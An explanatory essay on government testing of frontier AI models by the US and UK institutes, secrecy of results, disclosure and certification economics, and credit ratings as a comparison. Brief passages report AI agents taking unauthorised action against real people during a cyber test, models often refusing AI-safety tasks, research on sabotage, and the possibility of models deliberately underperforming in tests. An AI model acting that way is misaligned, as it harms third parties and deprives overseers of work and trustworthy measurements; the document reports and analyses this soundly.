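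CAISI has also published through a partner. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. The questions cover information that has both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a given substance. Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. According to FedScoop, the models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. These results are useful for understanding the industry as a whole, but they do not come from a confidential test of any company's next model.

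### The British record

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023. It had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Its access also depends on agreements with developers. UK AISI's review of 2025 describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that allows data sharing and joint publications, as well as government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute.

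UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of the trends it had seen, pooled results from two years of this testing. Pooled results can show how fast abilities are growing across the industry without exposing any one company's secrets, but they are less useful for judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

On 13 April 2026, UK AISI released a cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to its news feed. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so most readers could not have tested it themselves. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the evaluation showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

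The same month, AISI researchers published a study of whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety. They found no confirmed case, according to a summary by the website Nexairi, but they also found that two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with safety-related tasks. A one-line verdict of "no sabotage" would have been accurate but omitted the refusals, which matter if developers plan to use such models for safety work.

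In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called TLO. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had managed six and seven. NIST (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. NIST also told readers how the test fell short of a real attack, since the simulation has no active defenders, does not penalise setting off alarms and contains a deliberate route to the target.

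AISI has also disclosed a serious failure of its own. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that AISI changed its testing procedures afterwards. The disclosure embarrassed both AISI and two companies it depends on for access, which is some evidence that it does not publish only what suits its partners. Still, outsiders do not know how AISI chose which results to publish, and the unpublished results could be different.

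### DeepSeek's account and CAISI's

A published government test can give the public a result to compare with a developer's own claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) instead found it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The two sides agreed where they ran the same test. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's benchmarks, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the company's result. It did this to rule out mistakes in its own set-up. The disagreement came from the choice of tests:

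| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks on which its model did well. The model's training data may also have included public test questions, or close copies of them, which would raise its score without making it more capable. CAISI's results fit both explanations. CAISI committed to its own set of tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

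To give each model a single score, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, 200 points of ability triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

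The score depends partly on judgement, because CAISI chose to give five subject areas equal weight. CAISI also acknowledged that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. Readers can dispute these choices because CAISI published them, but they cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that developers cannot train on it.

Readers can't make such a comparison for CAISI's recent tests of unreleased American models, because the developer's account is usually the only one. In a blog post covered by CyberScoop, OpenAI described its work with the American and British institutes and credited NIST with insights into two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had more reason to report problems that outsiders had helped it find than any problems it had left unfixed, and there was no government report to check its account against.

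Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, both listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. It took this as a sign that AISI was more skilled. It might also mean that CAISI's findings were classified, or that the companies were not allowed to mention them.

Developers can still gain from tests whose results stay secret. Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its work with both governments would help manage risks in ways that "build public trust and confidence". But a company can announce that it takes part whether its model does well or badly, so until someone publishes the results, the announcement shows little beyond the company's willingness to be tested.

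### Why officials withhold results

The public knows the official case for secrecy mainly from leaks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. When asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

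President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It calls for a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. It also directs the Treasury and two security agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for cyber abilities (quoted in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

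Evaluators have good reason to keep test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test without gaining the skill it is supposed to measure. Publishing the details of a successful attack is also dangerous. But neither point justifies withholding a verdict. AISI had published its evaluation of Mythos two months before the pause, and CAISI itself said publicly in July that Kimi K3 could break into weakly defended networks. Officials could reply that a verdict on an unreleased model is more sensitive, because thieves could use it to learn which company's systems are worth breaking into. That would justify delaying the verdict until the model's release, as with the two reports of 2024, but not withholding it permanently.

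Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He accepted that the National Security Agency's expertise was critical and wanted it to work with CAISI. Less than three weeks later, NIST (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2. There is no evidence that the letter caused this, but the reports published since are of the kind Budd praised most.

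The secrecy extends to the rules for testing. The White House finalised its voluntary cyber tests in August without immediately explaining what it would measure or how it would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost everything of substance was redacted. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information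 on AI Testing Framework*.

Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that deciding such matters in secret is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The objection to secrecy is stronger for the framework than for individual results, because a government can publish its criteria without revealing anything about a company's model. Readers also need to know the criteria to interpret a published "pass".

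### Independent of fees, dependent on politics

A government institute that reaches an unwelcome conclusion can lose access to a developer's models, even though it has no client to lose. The American agreements are voluntary, and Transformer notes that no developer has a legal obligation to listen to CAISI. CAISI's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer also counts a government loan, which brings the year's funding to about $15 million, and puts the British figure at almost six times that. With little money and no power to compel developers, CAISI has reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

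CAISI's political superiors have more direct influence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, a decision that Transformer linked partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director resigned after a few months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. ABC News said in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, since the centre could use the money to run better tests while the White House controlled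 the results.

The published reports show some signs of political aims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It also compared the model's downloads with those of its rivals. Censorship can matter to users, but downloads measure competition and have little to do with whether a model is safe. The headline findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* were that the Chinese models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

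CAISI has nevertheless published results that did not suit this message. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese models with downloadable weights. Political pressure is therefore more likely to have shaped what CAISI chose to test and publish than to have altered its measurements. Britain also has political aims, but they give it a reason to publish. According to Reuters, Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, and that Britain would work with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, to help shape a technology dominated by the United States and China.

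In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days earlier, according to Transformer, but its evaluation had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Officials later pressed the department to help restore access. CAISI may have found a grave danger or nothing new. Its results were not published, so neither Anthropic's customers nor the public could judge whether the government was right to block the models or to relent later.

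## How much can a grade reveal?

When CAISI publishes nothing about an AI model, readers have to decide what the silence means. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, usually with examples such as used cars, diamonds and boxes of fruit. Their models leave out much of what makes AI hard to evaluate, but show when silence, a pass or a letter grade is informative.

### Why silence can be bad news

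*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of closed boxes that each hold zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may print the number on the outside. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so the seller never lies but can leave the label off or write something vague.

Suppose a box has no label. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more, and a seller with one could have written "at least one", so the buyer concludes that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. The seller can foresee this and does best by printing the true number.

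Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the fullest boxes leave the silent group first. If buyers at first assumed that an unlabelled box held 50 apples, every seller with more than 50 would add a label. The remaining unlabelled boxes would average about 25, so sellers with more than 25 would add labels too, and so on until only empty boxes were unlabelled.

Applied to AI, the argument implies that a developer with a fairly safe model would agree to an evaluation even if no law required it, and that readers should assume the worst of a developer that refuses. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before, but it requires that the seller know the product's quality and that disclosure and checking cost nothing.

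In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He also pointed out that the result assumes the buyer can check both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. To make this correction, the buyer has to know how many facts there were. Ten excellent benchmark scores are much less impressive if the developer ran 212 tests than if it ran 12.

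Real readers may not be this suspicious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence when they had no repeated feedback, and the senders' guesses about how receivers would act were accurate on average. The public gets little feedback about unpublished test results, so silence probably benefits developers more than the theory predicts.

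### Innocent reasons for silence

Readers should not assume the worst about a silent developer if it may have a good reason to keep quiet. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) recounts Verrecchia's 1983 result that if disclosure itself harms sellers, those with relatively poor products will stay silent. Disclosure can harm AI developers by revealing trade secrets that help rivals. Suppose that models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing the evidence hurts a developer as much as losing 20 points in readers' estimation. Developers with scores below 40 then stay silent, and readers put them at 20, the average for the group. The cutoff is 40 because a developer with that score would gain 20 points by publishing, just enough to offset the harm.

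In 1985 Dye showed that silence also survives if some sellers have no evidence to disclose. The same logic applies to a developer that has evidence but cannot release it, for instance because officials tested the model in a classified setting. Let *p* be the share of developers that are free to publish, and let safety run from 0 to 1. A developer that is free to publish does so if its score is above a cut-off *x*, which is also what readers estimate for a silent model:

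*x* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *x* × *x*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *x*]

The top of the fraction combines the developers that cannot publish, whose average score is ½, with those that choose not to, whose average is *x*/2. The bottom is the share of all developers that are silent. If everyone can publish, *x* is zero and every developer with a score above zero publishes. If one developer in ten cannot publish, *x* is about 0.24, and if half cannot, it is about 0.41. A few developers that cannot publish therefore make it possible for many low-scoring ones to stay silent without being identified. This also harms the developers that cannot publish, since in the one-in-ten case readers estimate their score at 0.24 when their true average is 0.5.

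A redaction statement can partly undo the damage. An evaluator that has seen the missing evidence can tell readers that the evidence would not change the conclusion, which separates the developer from those with something to hide. If every innocent developer could get such a statement, readers could go back to assuming the worst about developers without one. Once the statements became routine, a summary without one would look suspicious, so developers would have a reason to allow them.

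The statement is only a partial fix because it covers just what the evaluator saw, and readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement of what is material. It is also less useful when the answer is unwelcome. In its statement on its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR warned readers how much they were taking on trust, but readers could not weigh the missing evidence themselves. CAISI publishes no such statements about American models, and its silence has so many possible explanations that readers can infer very little from it about any one model.

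### Honest grades from a biased rule

A developer can also benefit when every grade is honest, if it can influence the grading rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but can choose what kind of investigation to run. To apply the paper's numbers to AI, suppose that 30 of every 100 models are acceptable, and that the public will accept a model if it is at least 50% likely to be acceptable. The public knows both the 30% figure and the rule for awarding a pass.

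| Rule | Acceptable models passed | Unacceptable models passed | Correct decisions by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Pass only acceptable models | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Pass acceptable models and 3/7 of the others | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Without an evaluation, the public rejects every model, because a model is only 30% likely to be acceptable, which is below the public's standard. A perfect evaluation gets 30 models accepted. The developers do best under the last rule, which passes 60 models. Half of those are unacceptable, so a passed model is exactly 50% likely to be acceptable, which meets the public's standard, and all 60 are accepted.

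The share 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If an evaluator passes every acceptable model and a share *r* of the others, the chance that a passed model is acceptable is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*r*). This falls to one half when *r* is 3/7, and if *r* were any higher, the public would stop accepting passed models. If the public wanted to be 90% sure, it would get a better rule, because the evaluator could pass only one in 21 of the unacceptable models. About 33 in every 100 models would then pass.

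Every grade is truthful, and the public decides sensibly given what it knows. But it gets 70 decisions out of 100 right, the same number as if it had rejected every model without looking at the grades. All the benefit of the evaluation goes to the developers. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under a rule designed this way, a failing grade is completely reliable, while a pass leaves the reader on the borderline between accepting and rejecting.

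A weak test can have the same effect as drawing lots to decide which bad models to pass, which no evaluator would do. If a three-week test without access to a model's internals misses the danger in three of every seven unacceptable models, it produces the last row of the table. The developer can get this result without pressuring the evaluator, by agreeing to three weeks of testing and refusing six.

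The example assumes that someone fixes the rule in advance, tells the reader what it is and reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to medical trials, which leading journals will publish only if the researchers registered the design before enrolling anyone. AI evaluations often don't meet these conditions. The White House has not released the framework for its voluntary tests, so a reader who learned that a model had passed could not tell which row of the table applied. This makes things worse for the public, because a reader who knows the rule will accept at most 60 models, while one who takes every pass as proof of safety could accept all 100.

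### What a monopoly certifier can hold back

In the prosecutor's case, the party that wants a favourable verdict designs the test. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) considers a certifier that designs its own test to earn as much as possible. In a class of markets, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. It can still keep much of the value the market creates.

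*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows why sellers would pay for a certificate that reveals so little. In a simplified version of its example, products are worth anything from $0 to $100, and only the sellers know what each is worth. The certifier charges $50 and gives every paying seller the same certificate. Buyers pay $50 for a certified product, which is the average value, and nothing for an uncertified one, because they assume it is worthless. Every seller is then just willing to pay $50 for the certificate, since it lets them sell for $50. Buyers learn only that the product is not the worst. Without the certifier, sellers would also have charged $50, but they would have kept the money.

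The seller of a $90 product would prefer an exact certificate, but nobody offers one. Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival certifier could charge that seller $20 for an exact certificate, leaving the seller with $70. As other sellers of good products followed, the average value of products with the original certificate would fall, and unravelling would begin again. But competition does not guarantee full disclosure, because certifiers may also compete for clients by being lenient, which makes ratings shopping possible.

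The certifier in Lizzeri's model wants to maximise its fees, which does not fit an evaluator like Transluce that takes no payment from the developer. The model also assumes that the seller knows its product's quality perfectly. AI developers often don't know what their systems can do, and much of the value of an outside test comes from finding out.

Celik and Strausz extend the theory to sellers with partial knowledge. The owner of a used car, for example, knows some of its faults but learns the exact tyre wear and emissions only from the inspection. A certifier can therefore draw out what the seller already knows, produce new information, or do both. Celik and Strausz show that a profit-seeking monopoly certifier draws out as much of the seller's knowledge as it can but limits how much new information it produces, even when testing costs it nothing.

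The certifier can draw out what sellers know by offering meaningless certificates at a range of public prices. In the paper's main example, a seller who is 80% sure of having a good product pays 0.64 for a certificate (on a scale where a good product is worth 1), and buyers infer the 80% from the price. If the cheaper contracts included an informative test, confident sellers would expect to do well on it and choose those contracts, so the certifier would have to cut the prices of its other contracts to keep those sellers. In the example, the certifier earns most by not testing.

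Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to collect new information. The distinction between new information and what the developer already knows is useful for interpreting AI evaluations, even those not done for profit. METR used its assurance checklist to gather what Anthropic already knew, while METR's own tests could show something neither organization knew. A summary based mainly on the developer's answers and scores can be accurate without reducing the most important uncertainty.

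A grade can also change the product. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a seller that chooses how good to make its product. A certifier gives the seller more reason to make a good one, though quality is still lower than it would be if buyers could see everything. For AI, this incentive may matter more than the information in the grade, since a developer that expects an informative grade has a reason to fix problems before release.

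### The case for coarse grades

So far, vague grades have served the developer or the certifier. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that a certifier that cares only about informing the public may also choose vague grades. The argument depends on evaluation being voluntary and costly for the party being evaluated.

Suppose again that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the staff time and risk to secrets make an evaluation as bad for a developer as losing 40 points. If the evaluator publishes exact scores, only developers above 80 apply, so readers put unevaluated models at 40. A developer at 70 stays away because applying would leave it with 70 minus 40, or 30. Under a pass-fail scheme with the bar at 50, readers put passed models at 75 and the others at 25. A pass raises readers' estimate by 50 points, more than the 40 a developer loses by applying, so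 every developer above 50 applies.

| Scheme | Developers that apply | Typical error in readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | None | 29 points |
| Exact scores | Above 80 | 21 points |
| Pass or fail, bar at 50 | Above 50 | 14 points |
| Pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | Above 40 | 10 points |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across all models, including those whose developers did not apply. The pass-fail scheme discards most of what the evaluator measured but still leaves the public better informed, because more developers take part. The mixed scheme does better still, because the best models get exact scores and developers of middling models still find a pass worth applying for. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, in their model, giving everyone exact scores is never the most informative choice. But pass-fail is not always better than exact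 scores. In this example, it loses its advantage if the cost falls below about 31 points.

Exact scores can even deter every developer from applying. If the number of models rose in proportion to the score, high scores would be more common than low ones, and readers would think well of unevaluated models too. At a cost of 40 points, no developer would then apply for an exact score, but many would still apply for a pass.

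Environmental labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels from rich countries. Only five of these used exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels they found did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. This is weak evidence for the theory, because governments may be more likely to require a label where quality is easy to measure. But difficulty understanding numbers does not seem to explain the difference, since the Federal Trade Commission tested the EnergyGuide label and found that consumers learned most from exact costs.

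The case for coarse grades therefore applies mainly to voluntary evaluations, though most arrangements between AI developers and evaluators today are voluntary. A developer with a middling model might refuse to have an exact score published but accept a coarse grade, because the model could still be rated "low risk". If a law required every developer to take part, evaluators would no longer need coarse grades to persuade them, and using such grades would only give readers less information.

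Asseyer and Weksler reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a certifier charges so much for a very precise certificate that only some sellers buy it. A less precise certificate can leave the market better informed because more sellers buy it and disclose the result. The sellers' customers cannot see who applied for a certificate, so a seller with a bad result can pretend never to have applied. An evaluator can prevent that by announcing each evaluation when it begins, as Anthropic allowed METR to do in 2026.

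Vagueness may also help keep a certifier honest. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have no reason to bribe anyone for a certificate that reveals nothing. It also finds that a somewhat noisy grade can in some cases protect the certifier's credibility by making honest certification more attractive to good producers.

### When the evaluator may be wrong

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid the problem of imperfect measurement by defining "guilty" or "acceptable" as whatever the best available investigation would find. This is mathematically sound, but it means that the 30 acceptable models in the 30% example are the ones that would pass the best test anyone could run today, and some of them may still be dangerous.

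AI evaluators cannot easily say how often they are wrong. Suppose that 30% of models are safe enough, and that an honest evaluator passes 90% of those. If it passes 5% of the dangerous models, a passed model is about 89% likely to be safe. If it passes 40% of them, a passed model is only 49% likely to be safe. The published grade is the same in both cases. To measure its error rate, the evaluator would need to test many models already known to be safe or dangerous, and few such models exist. If models deliberately underperformed in tests, errors would be most common where they do the most harm.

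Measurement error also weakens the argument that silence is bad news. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A model with a true score of 55 will fail about 37% of the time. Its developer might refuse testing for fear of bad luck, so readers can no longer treat a refusal as an admission. A model with a true score of 45 will pass about 37% of the time. If its developer could commission three independent evaluations and publish only the best, it would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one pass.

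Coarse grades hide the uncertainty in an estimate, and exact scores can too if they are published without a margin of error. METR avoided this by giving a wide range around its estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. A grade with a boundary at a twofold increase would have put Anthropic on one side, although the evidence was compatible with both.

Grossman proposed a different solution for products whose quality buyers can't check. A carmaker may not be able to prove that its cars are well built, but anyone can see when one breaks down. If a working car is worth $20,000 to the buyer and a broken one $5,000, a warranty that pays $15,000 for a breakdown leaves the buyer equally well off either way. The buyer then doesn't need to know how well the car is built, and a seller that offers a smaller warranty arouses suspicion.

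An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for harm its model causes, which might reassure a business worried about losing its data. The promise would be worth little if a catastrophe cost more than the developer owned, or if nobody could trace the harm to the model. Grossman's basic model also assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, but some of the most serious risks from AI come from users who set out to cause harm.

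## How do credit ratings turn confidential facts into a letter?

Credit rating agencies can measure how often they are wrong because they have seen, in thousands of cases, whether a company paid its debts on time. AI evaluators have seen too few outcomes to do the same. The three largest agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch. S&P's scale runs from AAA to D, with plus and minus signs marking smaller steps called notches. Grades of BBB- and above are "investment grade", and lower ones are "speculative grade" or, informally, junk.

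### One bond, from request to downgrade

Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow $500 million by selling bonds. It asks an agency for a rating, agrees to pay a fee and signs a letter that requires the agency to keep the company's information confidential. The company already owes $1.5 billion and earns $500 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, so the new bonds would raise its debt from three to four times those earnings.

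Anyone can work that out from the published accounts. The agency's analysts also get internal budgets and forecasts, and meet the executives. The finance director tells them the company is negotiating to sell a division for $600 million and will use the money to repay debt. The division earns $50 million a year. When the analysts put the sale into their model, debt falls to about 3.1 times earnings. They also judge how steady the company's profits are, since a steady business can safely carry more debt.

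The lead analyst recommends a grade to a committee of colleagues, who question the analyst's assumptions and vote. Suppose the committee would have chosen BB+ without the sale, but chooses BBB- because it expects the sale to go through. The confidential information has then raised the company's rating by one notch, from speculative to investment grade.

Before publishing, the agency tells the company the result. The company can correct factual errors, ask the agency to remove confidential details, or appeal if it has new information. A company receiving its first rating can usually keep it private, which makes ratings shopping possible. The agency then publishes the letter and a short report that cannot mention the sale, so to an outsider, BBB- looks generous for a company with so much debt.

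The report may still contain a clue, because many reports state the financial ratios that would lead to an upgrade or downgrade. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025), a study of more than 20,000 S&P reports, found that 75% of reports now include such thresholds. If the agency warns that it may downgrade the manufacturer should debt stay above 3.5 times earnings, a careful investor can infer that the agency expects debt to fall. The investor can also check later whether the agency kept to its threshold.

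The agency keeps monitoring the company after publication. If the sale collapses, the committee meets again and may cut the rating to BB+, a speculative grade. The averages in S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) imply that about one in eleven companies rated BBB- drops to speculative grade within a year, while about one in 500 defaults.

### A legal channel for secrets

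In the 1990s, American companies could give favoured stock analysts important news before the public heard it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped this in October 2000 with Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD). Under this rule, a company that gives important non-public information to people likely to trade on it must also give it to everyone else.

If the rule had covered rating agencies, the manufacturer would have had to announce the sale or hide it from the agency's analysts. The SEC therefore exempted the agencies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017), companies could share non-public information with them for rating purposes as long as the resulting ratings were public.

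The exemption also created a natural experiment, because the agencies kept their access when stock analysts lost theirs. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005) reasoned in *Informational effects of regulation FD* that if ratings contain private information, a rating change should now give investors more new information than before. They used an event study, which measures how far a share price moves around an announcement after allowing for movements in the wider market. Share prices reacted more strongly to both downgrades and upgrades after the regulation. The result for upgrades was unusual, because most earlier research had found a clear reaction only to downgrades.

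This is good evidence that investors learned something new from ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings had become more accurate. The agencies might have been passing on the same facts as before, which stock analysts could no longer report to investors first. The later period also included a recession and several accounting scandals, which could have made investors more sensitive to any rating change.

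Congress removed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which advises Moody's, argued in *Repeal of Credit Ratings Agency Exemption from Regulation FD* (2010) that companies could keep sharing private information with rating agencies. It pointed out that registered agencies were no longer investment advisers, one of the groups the regulation covers, and that a separate law required them to prevent misuse of private information. Companies could also still share information with anyone who expressly agreed to keep it confidential.

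Companies may nevertheless have become more cautious. Ashiq Ali, Ningzhong Li and Hoyoun Kyung, writing for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared the timing of downgrades before and after the repeal, using data from 2006 to 2014. After the repeal, agencies were more likely to issue a downgrade in the five days following a company's earnings announcement. The researchers concluded that managers had begun to hold back bad news, so agencies learned it when the public did. The agencies may instead have waited for published figures because the same Act had increased their legal liability for inaccurate ratings. The earlier years also include the financial crisis, which makes them an awkward baseline. If the researchers are right, though, mere doubt about whether sharing was legal slowed downgrades, and vague access terms could delay an AI evaluator's findings in the same way.

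### What the letters have meant

In its definitions, S&P Global Ratings (2025) describes an AAA borrower's capacity to meet its commitments as "extremely strong", which is hard to compare with anything. The agency's default records are more useful. These are the average shares of companies that defaulted within one, five and ten years of holding each grade, from 1981 to 2024:

| Grade | One year | Five years | Ten years |
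|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

A letter rating ranks companies by risk, but the chance of default at each rating changes with the economy. Among companies rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. The chance of default also doesn't measure how much a lender could lose. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) gives the example of AxsessToday, an unrated Australian company that defaulted in 2018. Investors whose bonds were secured on its assets got all their capital back, while those with unsecured bonds got back about 34%.

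Outsiders can score the agencies because both the grades and most defaults are public and dated. One common score is the Gini ratio, which measures how well the grades separate companies that will default from those that won't. It is zero if the grades have no predictive value and 100% if they rank companies perfectly. S&P Global Ratings calculated a long-run average of 83% for defaults within one year and 69% within seven. Speculative-grade companies accounted for 41% of its ratings but 97% of defaults within a year. S&P calculated these figures itself, but anyone with the list of ratings and defaults can check them. They do not show how much the private information helped, since an analyst with only the published accounts might also rank companies well.

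The default record is much less useful for the safest grades. Within five years, companies rated AAA defaulted slightly more often than those rated AA. S&P attributes such results to small samples, not to higher risk among AAA companies. Even after 44 years and more than 3,500 defaults across all grades, outsiders cannot confirm from defaults alone that AAA is safer than AA.

AI catastrophes would be even harder to score. Suppose an evaluator grades 20 models "low risk" and none causes a catastrophe in the following year. If each model had a 1% chance of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 82%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 12%. Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe. Even that estimate is optimistic, because developers use similar methods and one flaw could affect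 many models at once. By contrast, rating agencies had more than 3,000 investment-grade companies to learn from in 2008, when 14 of them defaulted, according to Sheridan.

An AI evaluator could build a record on more frequent events, such as by predicting whether users will bypass a model's safeguards within a month of release. Accurate predictions would be some evidence of skill, but an evaluator that predicts misuse very well could still be poor at judging whether a model has hidden goals.

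### Enron

The American energy trader Enron was the largest rated company to default in 2001. All three big agencies had seen private information about it and kept it at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

In 1999, Enron gave Moody's what its executives called a comprehensive, "kitchen sink" disclosure of its finances. John Diaz, a managing director at Moody's, later told a Senate panel that this was a lie, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Credit-rating firm claims Enron lied*. Enron was using partnerships to hide huge debts, and Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them* reported Diaz's statement that Enron had not disclosed the existence of three of the partnerships. Private access probably made the damage worse, because investors knew that the agencies saw more than other analysts did. Investment Executive's *Credit raters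 face inquiry over Enron* relayed a press report that this access lent the ratings an "additional imprimatur".

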